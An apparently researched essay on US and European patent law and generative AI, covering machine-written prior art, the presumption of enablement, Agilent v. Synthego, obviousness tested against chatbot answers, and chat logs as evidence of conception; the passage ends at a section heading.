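The second step is open to challenge because the skilled person has always known more than any real person. The law presumes that the skilled person knows a thesis in a Freiburg library even if nobody has taken it off the shelf. Villasenor could correctly reply that the student who wrote the thesis understood it, but the courts in the library cases considered whether people could find a document and did not require proof that its author had understood it. Villasenor's rule would add a new condition, and an examiner usually could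 not tell from the text alone whether anyone had met it.

Yordy reaches a similar position by extending conception, the test for inventors, to prior art. Yordy compares machine-written text to a book typed by a monkey, which may be wonderful but has no value until someone reads it and sees what it is. A machine-written description would therefore count as prior art only with evidence that a person, or the AI system itself, had recognised the invention. That evidence could be a person's written analysis or simulated tests run by the AI system. Examiners would treat text as machine-written if they could not trace it to a person. Yordy admits that the system's owner may hold the evidence, in which case neither an examiner nor an accused infringer could easily get it.

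These two proposals lead to different results for the self-running laboratory. Suppose its software posts the enzyme mutation and the test results on a well-known public database, and no one reads the entry for a month. Yordy would probably count the entry as prior art from the first day, because the system had tested the enzyme. Villasenor would not count it until someone understood it, so a competitor who independently conceived and claimed the mutation during that month could patent something the public could already look up and use. Yordy's result is better, because the public gains little from a patent on a working invention it already has.

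The law professor Dennis Crouch is not worried that a machine wrote a piece of prior art if the work advances the field. He worries about the quantity of senseless text and how examiners will cope with it.

The engineer's forum post would probably pass all of these tests for coating number 17, which she understood and chose. The result is less certain for the other twenty-nine coatings on the list, because she may have read past them without considering whether they would work. If she did, they might not count as prior art on Villasenor's view. Under the current statute, they count on the same terms as number 17.

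### Finding one sentence among ten billion

Text that nobody could reasonably have found is not a printed publication, whether a person or a machine wrote it. In *Blue Calypso v. Groupon* (2016), the Federal Circuit considered a graduate student's report posted on a University of Maryland web page. Villasenor reads the decision as allowing a challenger to show that such a page was accessible by proving either that a search engine had indexed it or that it appeared in a prominent forum for the subject, but Groupon proved neither.

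Villasenor thinks a bulk database fails both tests, because people in a field do not treat a collection of nonsense as a prominent forum, and an index is of little help if only an extremely specific query finds the right entry. But the court also noted that Groupon had no evidence of a search "using any combination of search words" that would have found the report. A publisher could therefore argue that one successful query is enough, and could even post queries that lead to each entry. Yordy points to *In re Lister*, in which the Federal Circuit accepted that people could find a document by searching a database for keywords, although that database was not full of nonsense.

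The ten billion sentences about separators show why one successful query should not be enough. An engineer who has already chosen a material and a binder, and searches for both, still gets a million results. To reach a single sentence she must enter all five terms, and by then she has the whole combination and no longer needs the database. A competitor who has read her patent can easily write that query years later. This objection applies even if a language model has written every sentence clearly.

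By contrast, if a website that battery engineers often consult published only 200 plausible coatings, an interested engineer could read them all in an afternoon. Crouch cites a 2015 article in which Ben Hattenbach and Joshua Glucoft found it easier to justify counting "a focused set of high-quality variations" as prior art than millions of mostly useless ones. Courts have not adopted quality as a separate test, but it affects how much diligence a search requires.

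### The presumption that a publication is enabling

A publication that describes an invention defeats its novelty only if it enables a skilled person to make the invention. The Supreme Court required this in *Seymour v. Osborne* (1870). But examiners and courts presume that a publication is enabling, and the patent applicant or owner has to challenge that presumption.

In *Amgen v. Hoechst* (2003), the Federal Circuit presumed that everything in an earlier patent was enabled, including material described but not claimed. Examiners could already reject an application over an earlier patent without investigating whether that patent worked, and the court thought accused infringers should have the same advantage. It also wanted to spare trial judges a "mini-trial" about each earlier patent. In *In re Antor Media* (2012), the court extended the presumption to other publications that an examiner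 cites. The references in dispute included two academic articles on multimedia systems from 1987 and 1988, according to Foley & Lardner's *Federal Circuit Holds That Prior Art Cited by USPTO Is Presumptively Enabled*.

Crouch illustrates the effect with a conference paper that sketches a gearbox but leaves out the gear ratios and materials. The examiner may treat the paper as teaching an engineer how to build the gearbox. To overcome this, the applicant has to show that building it from the paper would take undue experimentation. MG-IP adds that only the part of the paper that matches the claim has to be enabling, so faults elsewhere in the paper do not help the applicant.

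Lawyers disagree about how heavy the applicant's burden is. According to Synthego's *Brief in Opposition*, filed in the Supreme Court in February 2026, a patent owner in litigation needs only a "non-frivolous argument" that the publication is not enabling, and the challenger must then prove that it is enabling. The blog 717 Madison Place quotes a Federal Circuit passage that instead places the burden of proving non-enablement on the patent owner or applicant. The difference matters most when nobody has tried what the publication describes, as will often be true of machine-written text.

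The presumption makes practical sense because most disputes about prior art do not involve enablement, and without the presumption a challenger might need expert evidence on every article, however ordinary. Hattenbach and Glucoft add that authors normally mean to describe something that works. This second reason does not apply to the output of software that fills slots in a template, because the software has no such intention.

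### What a publication does not have to prove

Two more rules make it easier for a text to block a patent than to support one. The first comes from *Rasmusson v. SmithKline Beecham* (2005), a dispute about using the drug finasteride to treat prostate cancer. Rasmusson's early applications contained no data showing that the treatment worked, and the Federal Circuit held that they could not support a patent on it. But the court held that a publication can defeat someone else's claim without "proof of efficacy". An untested proposal can therefore fail to earn its author a patent and still prevent the person who later tests it from getting one.

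The other rule is that an earlier publication can defeat a patent claim while teaching less than the patent itself must. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a patent owner who claims a class of things must enable skilled people to make and use the whole class. A publication has to enable only one embodiment, meaning one version of the invention that falls within the claim. If the engineer claims coatings between two and five micrometres thick, her application must teach skilled people to make them across that range, but an earlier article that teaches them to make a three-micrometre version is enough to defeat the claim.

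This difference is reasonable in itself, because a patent on the full range would take the three-micrometre coating away from people who already had it. The two rules cause trouble when combined with the presumption. A list of a million untested coatings may contain one that falls within the engineer's claim, and she would then have to explain why a skilled person could not have made it.

### *Agilent v. Synthego*

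The Federal Circuit applied all of these rules in *Agilent Technologies v. Synthego* on 11 June 2025. The case was about guide RNAs used in CRISPR gene editing. Cells quickly break down foreign RNA, so scientists at Agilent altered the chemistry near the ends of the guides to make them last longer. They made and tested about 250 versions. Agilent patented guides with such alterations that could still find their target.

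Synthego, a competitor, challenged Agilent Technologies' patents with an earlier application known as Pioneer Hi-Bred, which its applicant had abandoned. Agilent's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* describes the 146-page application as "at best, a test plan". By Agilent's count, the application covered 6³⁹ possible combinations of alterations, more than a quadrillion quadrillion. A text template with thirty-nine slots and six possible terms for each would produce the same number. Synthego relied on four sequences that were written out in full in the application. They had the alterations Agilent claimed, but the application reported no tests of them. Patent lawyers call such untested examples "prophetic".

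Agilent argued that two of the four had failed in its own tests. The other two were seventeen units long, which it said was the minimum for an unaltered guide, and nobody knew whether altered guides of that length would work. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board was not persuaded. It found that chemists had used these alterations for decades to protect RNA in other systems and could make a guide in about a day. Only seven of Agilent's roughly 250 guides had failed to cut DNA, which the board took as a sign that the results were predictable.

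Agilent's claims also required the guides to work. According to Noonan (2025), the board found this feature in the application's phrase "modified guide nucleotides", which it read as an indication that the sequences could function as guides. A language model can add a phrase like that to every entry in a list, so this part of the ruling may make machine-written lists more effective as prior art against claims that require a particular function.

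At the appeal hearing, Agilent's lawyer, the Stanford professor Mark Lemley, argued that the earlier application "threw everything at the wall" without teaching which possibilities would work. Patently-O's *Should Abandoned Applications Be Presumed Enabling?* (2025) reports that Judge Prost asked whether this was more than a dispute about the evidence. The Federal Circuit upheld the board's decision. It ruled that *Amgen v. Sanofi* governs what a patent must teach to be valid, not what a publication must teach to count as prior art (Patently-O, *Federal Circuit Clarifies Enablement Standards*, 2025). The earlier application needed to enable only one embodiment to count as prior art (Anderson, Sahlsten and Snakard, *Federal Circuit Clarifies Requirements for Whether a Prior-Art Reference is Enabling*, 2025).

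Lemley's argument was weak on these facts. The application spelled out the four sequences, and the other combinations did not make those four any harder to produce. A chemist also needs little help choosing a guide if almost every one works. The argument would be much stronger if a challenger had to assemble the invention from separate lists, or if only one candidate in ten thousand worked and finding it took years.

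This is also why bulk publishers print every combination. The five-slot template for separators does not, on its own, single out any particular coating. By publishing all ten billion sentences, a publisher writes each coating out, as the earlier application did with the four guides, and can argue that a challenger needs only one of those sentences.

Agilent itself raised AI when it asked the Supreme Court to review the case. It imagined someone using AI to list every compound that chemists can make and that researchers have ever considered as a cancer drug. It warned that the list might invalidate the patent of a company that later spent a fortune proving that one of those compounds cured cancer. Synthego replied that AI had nothing to do with the case. It also said that Agilent had not raised its objections to the presumption in the Federal Circuit, and had conceded there that a publication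 need not contain test data.

The Supreme Court refused review on 30 March 2026 (Kass, 2026, *High Court Turns Away CRISPR Patent Validity Dispute*). The refusal leaves the Federal Circuit's rules in force without endorsing them, and another patent owner can still challenge the presumption.

Agilent's cancer example raises a serious concern, but it assumes that the drug company has no answer. The company could show that a chemist could not have made the compound from the list without undue experimentation. It could also claim a dose or a combination of drugs that the list did not mention. If its claim required the drug to work in a particular way, it could try to prove that the listed version did not work that way. Under *Rasmusson*, a challenger does not need to produce test results, but this does not mean that a compound known to fail can defeat a claim to one that works. The company's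 position is weakest if the compound is easy to make and the list already names the disease, because the challenger then does not have to show that anyone knew the treatment worked.

A text that is not enabling can still be used to argue that an invention is obvious. According to Mondaq, an examiner can combine an unworkable idea from science fiction with real publications that explain how to carry it out. An applicant who shows that a machine-written description is not enabling may therefore still face an obviousness rejection that relies on it.

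### How convincing AI-written descriptions are

Stanford researchers Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, Victoria Fang (a former patent examiner), and Nicholas Ouellette tested whether AI tools could write the technical part of a patent application well enough to satisfy an examiner. They gave four technologies from fluid dynamics to two patent-drafting systems, Edge and Vaero, and to ChatGPT-4o. Two of the technologies already existed and had probably appeared in the models' training data. The other two were hypothetical, and nobody had worked out how to build them.

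Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the tools generally described existing technologies well enough for a skilled researcher to reproduce them, although with some errors. None of the tools found a workable solution for the hypothetical technologies, and they wrote plausible but wrong or speculative descriptions without indicating this. The researchers thought many of the texts, including some about the hypothetical technologies, would still have passed the scrutiny examiners currently apply.

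The study is small and its models are old, so it is a poor guide to how often a current system would fail. It is more useful as a warning that an examiner who cannot spot a false description in an application is unlikely to spot one in an article. The presumption of enablement also gives the examiner no reason to try. The researchers expect AI to lead to more inventions being wrongly refused patents because of earlier machine-written texts that "do not actually disclose those inventions".

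Machine-written texts also appear outside bulk databases. SLW's *Are Fake Papers Prior Art?* discusses a Harvard Kennedy School study that found 139 questionable papers on Google Scholar, probably written with GPT models. The researchers searched for phrases that chatbots use, such as "as of my last knowledge update". Many of the papers had already spread to several archives, which makes them hard to withdraw. They are a greater threat to an applicant than All Prior Art, because they appear in ordinary search results and look like reports of real experiments. Under the rules on public accessibility, a paper qualifies if people could find it, even if its contents are false.

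### Answers that nobody published

A language model may have been able to suggest the engineer's coating months before she asked for it. But if nobody had asked, or everyone who had asked kept the answer private, nothing was published. A model produces text only when someone enters a prompt, and the same prompt can lead to different texts. Until someone enters one, an examiner has no document to date or compare with the claim. The same is true of the unprinted template, which makes ten billion sentences possible but doesn't describe any particular coating.

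A challenger could fall back on the phrase "otherwise available to the public" in section 102, arguing that an answer is available if anyone can get it by typing a question. In *Helsinn v. Teva* (2019), the Supreme Court said this phrase is for material that does not fit neatly into the other categories. But being able to produce an invention on request is not the same as having one available. A chemist for hire might also have proposed the coating if asked, and nobody would treat the chemist's unspoken idea as prior art.

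Proof is also a problem, because a prompt that someone writes after reading the patent can easily contain part of the answer. A fairer test would put the engineer's original question to a copy of the model preserved from before the filing date. If the model named the coating every time, that would mainly be evidence of how easily a skilled person could have reached the invention, which concerns obviousness, not novelty.

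### The patent office's questions and the proposals for reform

On 30 April 2024, the USPTO published fifteen questions about AI and prior art. It asked whether machine-written disclosures count as prior art, whether the amount of human involvement should matter, and how examiners should deal with the volume of such disclosures. It also asked about obviousness, the presumption of enablement, and whether Congress should amend the statute.

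Agilent's petition quotes several replies. The drug company Novartis did not want long, automatically generated lists of theoretical compounds to defeat patents if they were speculative or did not work. The American Intellectual Property Law Association worried that applicants would have to disprove large numbers of references. IBM wanted the office to drop the presumption for all printed publications that examiners cite, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Agilent says America's innovators objected to the presumption "loudly and uniformly", but it chose replies that supported its own case.

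The office had said the replies would help it decide whether to issue guidance. In a February 2026 brief, Synthego still cited the request as an opportunity for the government to deal with these questions and mentioned no resulting guidance. The revised guidance of November 2025 is about inventorship.

Yordy would remove the presumption only for machine-written text, so anyone relying on such a text would have to show that it was enabling. This change is narrower than IBM's, but it requires examiners to know which texts machines wrote. It also would not have helped Agilent, since people wrote the application that defeated its patents. In a 2024 article that Agilent quotes, Henry Perritt objects more generally that making enablement too hard to contest "unnecessarily restricts the universe of inventions that can be patented".

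Crouch shares much of this concern. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot of Prior-Art Enablement*, he warns that a challenger can use hindsight to pick the right text out of billions of speculative ones that nobody can sort in advance. But in 2024 he also wanted empirical evidence of how serious the problem was. That is fair, because the best-known example of an untested text defeating valuable patents is still a human-written application from the early years of CRISPR.

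A better rule would depend on what the text contains, not on who wrote it. If a publication gives no sign that anyone has made or tested the thing it describes, the rule could require the party relying on the publication to show that a skilled person could make that thing. Synthego would probably have won under this rule too, because the board had evidence that the guides were easy to make and usually worked. The rule would matter more for a list of untried drugs, where a challenger would need a chemist to explain how to make the compound before the patent owner had to answer.

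## Obviousness when everyone can ask the same model

An unpublished chatbot answer is not prior art, but it can still endanger the battery engineer's patent. If anyone in her field could have got the same coating by asking the same question, a competitor will argue that it was obvious. That argument depends on whether the law assumes that the skilled person can use a chatbot.

### How judges decide what was obvious

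In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the US Supreme Court interpreted the obviousness rule that Congress had added to the patent statute in 1952. Judges consider four matters of fact, known as the Graham factors:

- what the prior art contains;
- how the claimed invention differs from it;
- how much skill an ordinary practitioner of the field has;
- other evidence, such as commercial success, a long-felt need or the failure of others.

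They then decide, as a question of law, whether the skilled person would have found the invention obvious. A challenger who combines several earlier documents must also show that this person had a reason to combine them and could reasonably expect the result to work.

The skilled person is not an inventor but does have some creativity. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), a case about an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor, the Supreme Court called this "ordinary creativity". Volpe Koenig's *Artificial Ingenuity* applies that phrase to chatbots that combine known techniques. The court also approved "obvious to try" reasoning. If a known problem has "a finite number of identified, predictable solutions", a skilled person has good reason to try them all, and a solution that works as expected probably took only ordinary skill.

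The Federal Circuit used this reasoning in *Geo. M. Martin Co. v. Alliance Machine Systems* (2010). The patent covered a machine that breaks stacks of corrugated board into bundles, with flexible clamps that press from above on stacks of uneven height. An earlier machine had its flexible clamp underneath. The patent owner's own expert said the flexible part could be only in the top clamp, the bottom clamp or both. Chief Judge Rader held that moving it from bottom to top was obvious.

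Examiners at the European Patent Office use the problem-and-solution approach, which Gierse, Buchheim and colleagues divide into four steps in *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*. For the engineer's claim 1, an examiner might start from an uncoated separator as the closest prior art. The difference is the coating, and the problem it solves is how to keep the separator from shrinking when hot. The examiner then asks whether a skilled person facing that problem would have used this coating, not just whether they could have. The problem must not hint at the solution, so the examiner may not define it as finding "a better coating".

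### The skilled person's tools

The factors the Federal Circuit usually lists for measuring ordinary skill are the problems in a field, earlier solutions to them, the speed of innovation, the sophistication of the technology and the education of the people who work in it. The list does not include the tools those people use. In *Mobil Oil v. Amoco* (1991), for example, a trial court heard experts argue for a bachelor's degree or a doctorate and settled on a master's degree in chemistry or chemical engineering, with two or three years' experience.

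In European patent law, the skilled person has average knowledge and the means for routine experiments, and the European Patent Office accepts in its guidelines that these means change over time. Gierse and colleagues report that the prevailing view in autumn 2025 was that this person did not yet routinely use generative AI. They think evidence such as textbooks, industry standards or expert testimony could show that practice in a field has changed.

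One of the three groups of questions the USPTO asked about AI in April 2024 concerned what the skilled person knows, according to WilmerHale's *USPTO Requests Comments Regarding AI's Impact* (2024). Mondaq's *USPTO Publishes Request for Comments* adds that the office asked how to treat AI as a tool available to inventors, and how it affects predictability and the range of fields in which a skilled person would look for answers. An earlier request in 2019 had produced no agreement. The USPTO recalled that some people had then thought AI could not affect the standard, because machines are not "persons".

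### Ryan Abbott's argument

Abbott, who represented Thaler in the DABUS cases, thinks the standard must change. Abbott (2019) sent the USPTO his article *Everything Is Obvious*, which argues as follows:

1. The skilled person represents the average worker in a field.
2. Average workers already use AI, and in time asking an AI system for a solution will be the normal way to do research.
3. The skilled person should therefore have the same AI, or eventually be the AI.
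4. What that AI finds easily is obvious.
5. AI keeps improving, so the bar keeps rising, and one day every invention may be obvious.

He would first add "technologies used by active workers" to the Federal Circuit's list. A court would replace the person with an AI system only once such systems had become the standard means of research in the field.

One reply, set out by Gierse and colleagues, is that the skilled person is a legal fiction who does not use real tools. On this view, an answer a model could have given is as irrelevant as an article someone could have written but did not. This is right about prior art but less convincing about skill, because courts already base the fictional person's education on real workplaces. A chemist who had never used a computer would be an unrealistic standard in 2026. The objection that machines are not persons does not apply to the first stage of Abbott's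 proposal, in which the skilled person is still human.

Existing surveys do not settle whether average workers use AI to find solutions. Abbott wanted applicants to disclose when an AI system had done the work of an inventor, so that the patent office could count such cases in each field. In the United States, an applicant who disclosed this today might be admitting that the claim has no human inventor, so the office would collect few honest answers.

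AI has spread faster than Abbott expected, which strengthens his argument. In 2019 he expected specialised systems such as IBM's Watson to spread through one field after another, and general AI to follow in perhaps twenty-five years. But general chatbots reached engineers in almost every field within about four years. The average worker is therefore plausibly a person with an AI assistant in far more fields than he predicted.

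The last sentence of section 103 says that the manner in which an invention was made cannot defeat a patent. This only stops a court from holding the engineer's use of a chatbot against her. Abbott would ask how easily other people in her field could have found the coating, and the answer would be the same if she had worked it out alone over ten years. His test is therefore consistent with this rule, even though it treats an invention as obvious when AI finds it easily. It does disadvantage inventors who don't use AI.

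The blog Written Description (2018) agreed with Abbott that the obviousness standard should adjust as computers make invention cheaper, but doubted that he had found the right way to adjust it, because few cases depend on how skilled the skilled person is. In *Geo. M. Martin*, for example, the small number of places where the clamp could go mattered much more than anyone's education. This objection weakens the first stage of the proposal, since adding one more factor to a list that rarely decides cases may change little. It is weaker against the later stage, because an imagined person who can get thirty solutions in a minute by asking for them differs from a graduate engineer in much more than education.

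The blog also raised the point that identifying a problem can take creativity. Abbott's AI solves a problem it is given. If nobody had noticed that separators shrink, or had connected the shrinking with battery fires, an inventor's main contribution might be identifying that problem. A model's quick solution would then be weak evidence of how obvious her invention was.

The prediction that everything will become obvious is the least certain part of the argument. Abbott himself mentions exceptions: an unusual insight, an AI system better than the standard one or, most likely, data that others lack. Some facts come only from experiments. Without shrinkage measurements for this coating, a model can guess a good thickness, but obviousness requires that a skilled person have a reasonable expectation of success, and a guess does not provide one. Automated laboratories may eventually make such experiments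 routine.

If the prediction came true, it would not necessarily be a disaster. In *KSR*, the Supreme Court warned against patents on advances that would happen anyway, and Abbott doubts that people will need patents as an incentive once average workers can invent routinely. The cost of clinical trials would still be a reason to protect new drugs.

In *Flash of Inspiration*, Perritt (2026) proposes a way for the patent system to avoid this outcome. He expects AI to make the results of methodical, Edison-style experiment obvious, but not the sudden insights he associates with Nikola Tesla. The proposal fits badly with the notes on section 103 in the U.S. Code, under which patentability does not depend on whether an invention came from long toil or a flash of genius. Perritt could answer that his test is whether systematic work would have led to the invention, regardless of who made it or how.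 But then a judge can apply that test directly, without looking for a flash of genius.

His claim that AI cannot have such insights is also hard to maintain after November 2026, when Khanna, Putterman and Song credited AI with the main ideas of their spanning-tree algorithm.

### Testing obviousness with a prompt

Abbott suggests measuring obviousness by whether standard AI systems can reproduce an invention. A court would first find out which systems people in the field use. If one had 35% of the market and another 20%, the court might consider both and reject the patent only if the invention was obvious to both. It could rely on experts who know the systems, or have someone give the systems the problem the invention solves. Abbott thinks relying on experts is more practical, because neither courts nor the patent office could count on access to a company's AI.

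Some models have since become easier to access. Gierse and colleagues count more than two million models on Hugging Face, a website where people can download a model and run it years later. According to the blog Internet and Technology Law, accused infringers will probably prompt a preserved model until its output contains every element of a patent claim.

If a competitor tries this against the engineer's claim 1 in 2031, it must use a model that was available before she filed on 1 September 2026. A newer model might have been trained on her published application or on what the battery industry has learned since. Perritt's appendix, in which Claude evaluates whether William Shockley's transistor ideas were obvious, illustrates the problem. Any current model has been trained on decades of electronics textbooks that build on the transistor, so its answer is a poor guide to what an engineer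 knew in the 1940s.

The filing date can also work against her. A model released in August 2026 would count as available, even though she got her answer from an older one in March. As models improve, an inventor who waits six months to file may be judged against a more capable skilled person.

The competitor must next word the prompt without including part of the solution. "How can I stop a battery separator shrinking when hot?" states only the problem, while "Which ceramic coating keeps a separator from shrinking?" already supplies half of the solution, the ceramic coating. Gierse and colleagues see a deeper difficulty in Europe, where the examiner formulates the problem only after reading the invention, so nobody could have asked the model that exact question at the time.

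But examiners already face the same hindsight problem when they judge what a skilled person would have found obvious. With a model, they can at least see how much the answer depends on the wording of the question, because they can change one word and ask again. The engineer's own first question is a useful comparison, though it is not neutral if finding the right question was part of her achievement.

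Even with a fixed prompt, the answers vary because models usually generate each word with some randomness, which settings such as "temperature" control. If the coating appears in only 2% of answers, a single run will probably miss it. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% for ten runs and 87% for a hundred. A competitor who runs the prompt a hundred times and shows the court one answer can make a rare suggestion look inevitable. Abbott accepts that his test needs a limit, such as a day of computing, but a day can allow thousands of runs. A fair test would fix the prompt, settings and number of runs in advance, and report every answer.

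Each answer may contain many suggestions. The engineer's coating was number 17 of thirty, and testing them all might take a laboratory months. Thirty is a finite number, but under *KSR* the solutions must also be predictable. If engineers could expect most of the thirty to work, picking number 17 was probably obvious, even if another coating was better. If the other twenty-nine failed and nobody could have predicted which one would work, the list was closer to a plan for research than to a solution. The chatbot's assurance that number 17 would work is little evidence of predictability if it said the same about the others.

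Claim 2 is harder to defeat by prompting a model, because the engineer found the thickness range by experiment. But US courts usually consider it obvious to find the best range for a known material by routine testing. If the coating was obvious, she would need to show that her range had an unexpected effect, such as stopping the shrinkage at a temperature where slightly thinner and thicker layers both fail. For claim 3, the competitor would have to ask the model how to apply the coating. If the model described her method every time, that would be good evidence against the claim.

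Mondaq's *AI Can Almost Generate Evidence of Patent Obviousness* points out that if AI can invent, its answers are irrelevant to what an ordinary person would find obvious. Similarly, a brilliant engineer might have named the coating at once, and that would not count against the patent. The model's answer therefore matters only if Abbott's other premises also hold, namely that ordinary engineers had the model and would have asked it.

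Gierse and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which each side could submit a model's outputs much as it submits an expert's opinion. A patent owner, for instance, could show that a thousand runs never produced the invention. This seems better than a pass-or-fail test, because a judge can give more weight to a specific answer that a model often gives to a neutral question than to a lucky one.

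### Why a European board ignored ChatGPT

The nearest decisions so far concern the meaning of words in a claim. In the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 1193/23* (2025), the company Rieter defended a patent on safely starting and stopping the rotors of a yarn-spinning machine. At the hearing on 15 April, Rieter read out ChatGPT's answers about the German terms for "position control", "check" and "monitor". It wanted "check" to mean a single test, so that an earlier patent on continuous monitoring would not count against its own.

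Rieter had not filed the chatbot's answers in writing, so the board could not consider their exact content. It added that they were irrelevant in any case, because a claim means what the skilled person understands by it. In the board's view, the growing use of chatbots did not justify assuming that an answer reflected that understanding. The user does not know what data the model learned from, and the answer can depend heavily on the context and wording of the question. The board suggested technical literature as better evidence. It rejected all six versions of Rieter's claims, four for lack of novelty and two for lack of inventive step.

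Two other decisions are consistent with this. According to GJE's *AI chatbot output as evidence at the EPO*, the board in T 206/22 also objected that a chatbot may draw on documents from after the relevant date. In T 535/21, a party submitted an answer from Microsoft's Copilot about whether microcontrollers are more secure than microprocessors. The board thought the answer might well be right but wanted independent sources, and noted that Copilot came with a warning about errors.

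None of these boards had to decide whether a skilled person would use a chatbot to solve a technical problem. Gierse and colleagues observe that a preserved model would meet the objection about later documents, but it would not meet the objections about unknown training data and sensitivity to wording. MLex's *European Patent Office judge says AI could force change in obviousness threshold* suggests that opinion inside the office is changing. No US court appears to have ruled on whether a model's answers can prove obviousness.

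### Do people who use the same models get the same ideas?

If AI leads many engineers to the same solution, a court has more reason to think that the solution was within ordinary reach. The first experiments on whether AI makes people's ideas more alike used creative writing. In a 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, about 300 people wrote very short stories, and some of them could get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories also resembled one another more. In another 2024 study, by Barrett Anderson, Jash Shah and Max Kreminski, 36 people used either ChatGPT or another creativity aid. Different ChatGPT users produced more similar ideas and felt less responsible for them.

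A larger experiment, published in 2025 by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, found the opposite. More than 800 people saw ideas from ChatGPT, from earlier participants or from both before suggesting their own. Seeing many AI ideas made the group's ideas more diverse, though not more creative. These participants read examples instead of conversing with the model, which may explain part of the difference. Whether AI narrows a group's ideas may therefore depend on how people use it.

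Switching to another company's model may not produce very different ideas. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) compared people and a range of models on standard creativity tests, and found that the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. In another 2025 study, *Artificial Hivemind*, 25 models each wrote fifty metaphors about time, and most were variations on time as a river or a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) has since re-evaluated that evidence. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites research in which more capable models made more similar errors.

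But similar wording can hide different ideas. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied computer code submitted to contests on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. He compared entries to the same contest by their literal text and by a measure of their overall approach. The text had become more alike, but he found no sign that the approaches had. This study is the closest of these to engineering, and it counts against the simple story that everyone with a chatbot has the same idea. However, contestants can gain by trying what others have not, while an engineer who just wants a separator to stop shrinking has less reason to look for something unusual.

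None of these experiments asked engineers to invent something. A metaphor about time has no correct answer, but a separator must survive heat and let ions through, so engineers would often choose the same few materials even without AI. A useful study would give the same technical problem to engineers with and without a model, and compare how often solutions matched within each group.

### Are two users of one model independent inventors?

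American courts already consider whether several people made an invention at about the same time. Patently-O (2008) quotes the Federal Circuit's rule that near-simultaneous invention by "equally talented inventors working independently" may or may not indicate obviousness, depending on the circumstances. If two people start from the same prior art and soon reach the same result, the step from that art to the result may not have been large.

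In *Geo. M. Martin*, a competitor had independently built a machine with every feature of the patent's asserted claims, and people in the United States knew of it almost three months before the patent application. The trial judge assumed that the patent's inventors had been first, so the machine was not prior art. The judge still counted it as evidence of obviousness. According to Finnegan's *Last Month at the Federal Circuit*, the appeals court weighed it together with strong evidence from two earlier machines.

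IPWatchdog's *Simultaneous Invention as Secondary Evidence of Obviousness* (2019) contrasts that case with an earlier stage of the CRISPR dispute. In 2018, the Federal Circuit upheld a finding that using CRISPR in eukaryotic cells was not obvious, although several groups had succeeded at about the same time. Their efforts showed that scientists had good reason to try, but not that they had expected to succeed.

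The battery engineer and her rival worked independently in the sense that they had no contact with each other, but both got the coating from the same chatbot. Their agreement may show only that the model tends to give the same answer, just as two witnesses may agree because they read the same newspaper report.

Two engineers who find the same fact in the same handbook also share a source, but nobody would object, because the handbook is prior art and the skilled person is presumed to know it. The chatbot's unpublished answer is not prior art, so whether the two users' agreement counts depends on whether the skilled person has access to the chatbot. If so, two ordinary engineers with ordinary tools both reached the coating, which is good evidence of obviousness. If not, the coincidence mostly reflects the model rather than their field. A competitor who relies on the agreement must therefore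 still prove that engineers commonly ask AI for solutions.

Choosing from the list is different, because there the engineers used their own judgement. If both had picked at random from the same thirty coatings, the chance of a match would have been one in thirty. Both chose number 17, which suggests that it stood out to people with their training. But a court hears about the rival only because the two choices matched. If seven engineers had picked at random from the same list, the chance that at least two of them agreed would be 53%, and a popular chatbot may give such a list to hundreds. The competitor would need to know how many others saw the list and what they chose, and most of them will never have filed anything.

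## Chat logs as proof of who had an idea and when

The battery engineer and her rival can each produce a chat log, the stored record of a user's prompts and a model's answers, in which the coating appears on a certain day. Under the old first-to-invent rules, whoever had the earlier log might have won the patent, but under present US law an early chat does not beat an earlier filing. The engineer first read about the coating on 3 March 2026, but she filed on 1 September, after her rival had filed on 1 June. Her link of 20 April can help her only if it made the chat public.

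### What an early date can still prove

A date of conception still matters if one applicant took the idea from the other. Suppose the engineer had told the rival about her thickness range at a trade fair in May, and he had put it in his June application. She could ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board for a derivation proceeding if she had also filed an application. She would have one year from the publication of his application or the grant of his patent, whichever came first. Finnegan explains that the petition needs substantial, corroborated evidence, including at least one affidavit stating how the idea reached him and that she did not authorise his filing. A chat log from April could help show that she had the range by then. She would need an email, a slide or someone who overheard the conversation to show that she told him.

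The rival could answer with a chat log of his own. Under *Selner*, the wound-ointment case, proof of independent conception defeats a derivation charge. A chat that contains the range and predates the trade fair would be good evidence that he did not get it from the engineer. But if the model proposed the range, the same chat would help a competitor argue that no human conceived the claimed invention.

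Derivation cases will probably stay uncommon. Crouch (2025) calls them narrow and rare exceptions to the first-to-file rule in *Love Letters Gone Wrong*. *Selner* depended on emails from Valentine's Day, and the first person to file won. The Board had framed the case as a contest over who invented first, which the appeal judges considered a harmless error.

Dates also help settle disputes among colleagues. If an assistant says he suggested the thickness range on 9 April, the engineer could answer with a chat from 8 April in which she asked the model to tidy up her results.

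Someone else may also have published her idea. The American grace period covers another person's disclosure if that person got the subject matter from the inventor, or if the inventor had already publicly disclosed it. Suppose the engineer had sent her link only to the supplier, and he had then described the coating on a forum under his own name. Sending him the link probably would not have made the coating public in the United States, so she would have to file a declaration under the patent office's Rule 130 that the coating came from her. The chat and her message to him with the link would support it.

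A company that used an invention before someone else patented it may have a defence to infringement, called a prior user right. Section 273 of the US statute requires commercial use in the United States at least one year before the patent's effective filing date, or before the inventor's own public disclosure if that came earlier within the grace period. The company must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The engineer could not use the defence against the rival's patent, because she learned of the coating only three months before he filed. A chat log would also be weak evidence of commercial use, since it can show only that people discussed a process. Britain and Germany also protect people who had made serious preparations by the relevant filing date, so a log about ordering equipment might help there.

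Dates of invention also still decide some disputes about older patents. Burgy, MacAlpine and colleagues (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Proving Inventorship*, expect the old and new rules to coexist until 15 March 2034, and perhaps until 2039 for patents with extended terms. Logs from today's chatbots cannot help prove those dates, because the old rules cover applications from before 16 March 2013. But disputes under the old rules produced most of the law on how an inventor proves when she had an idea.

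### Corroboration and the witnessed notebook

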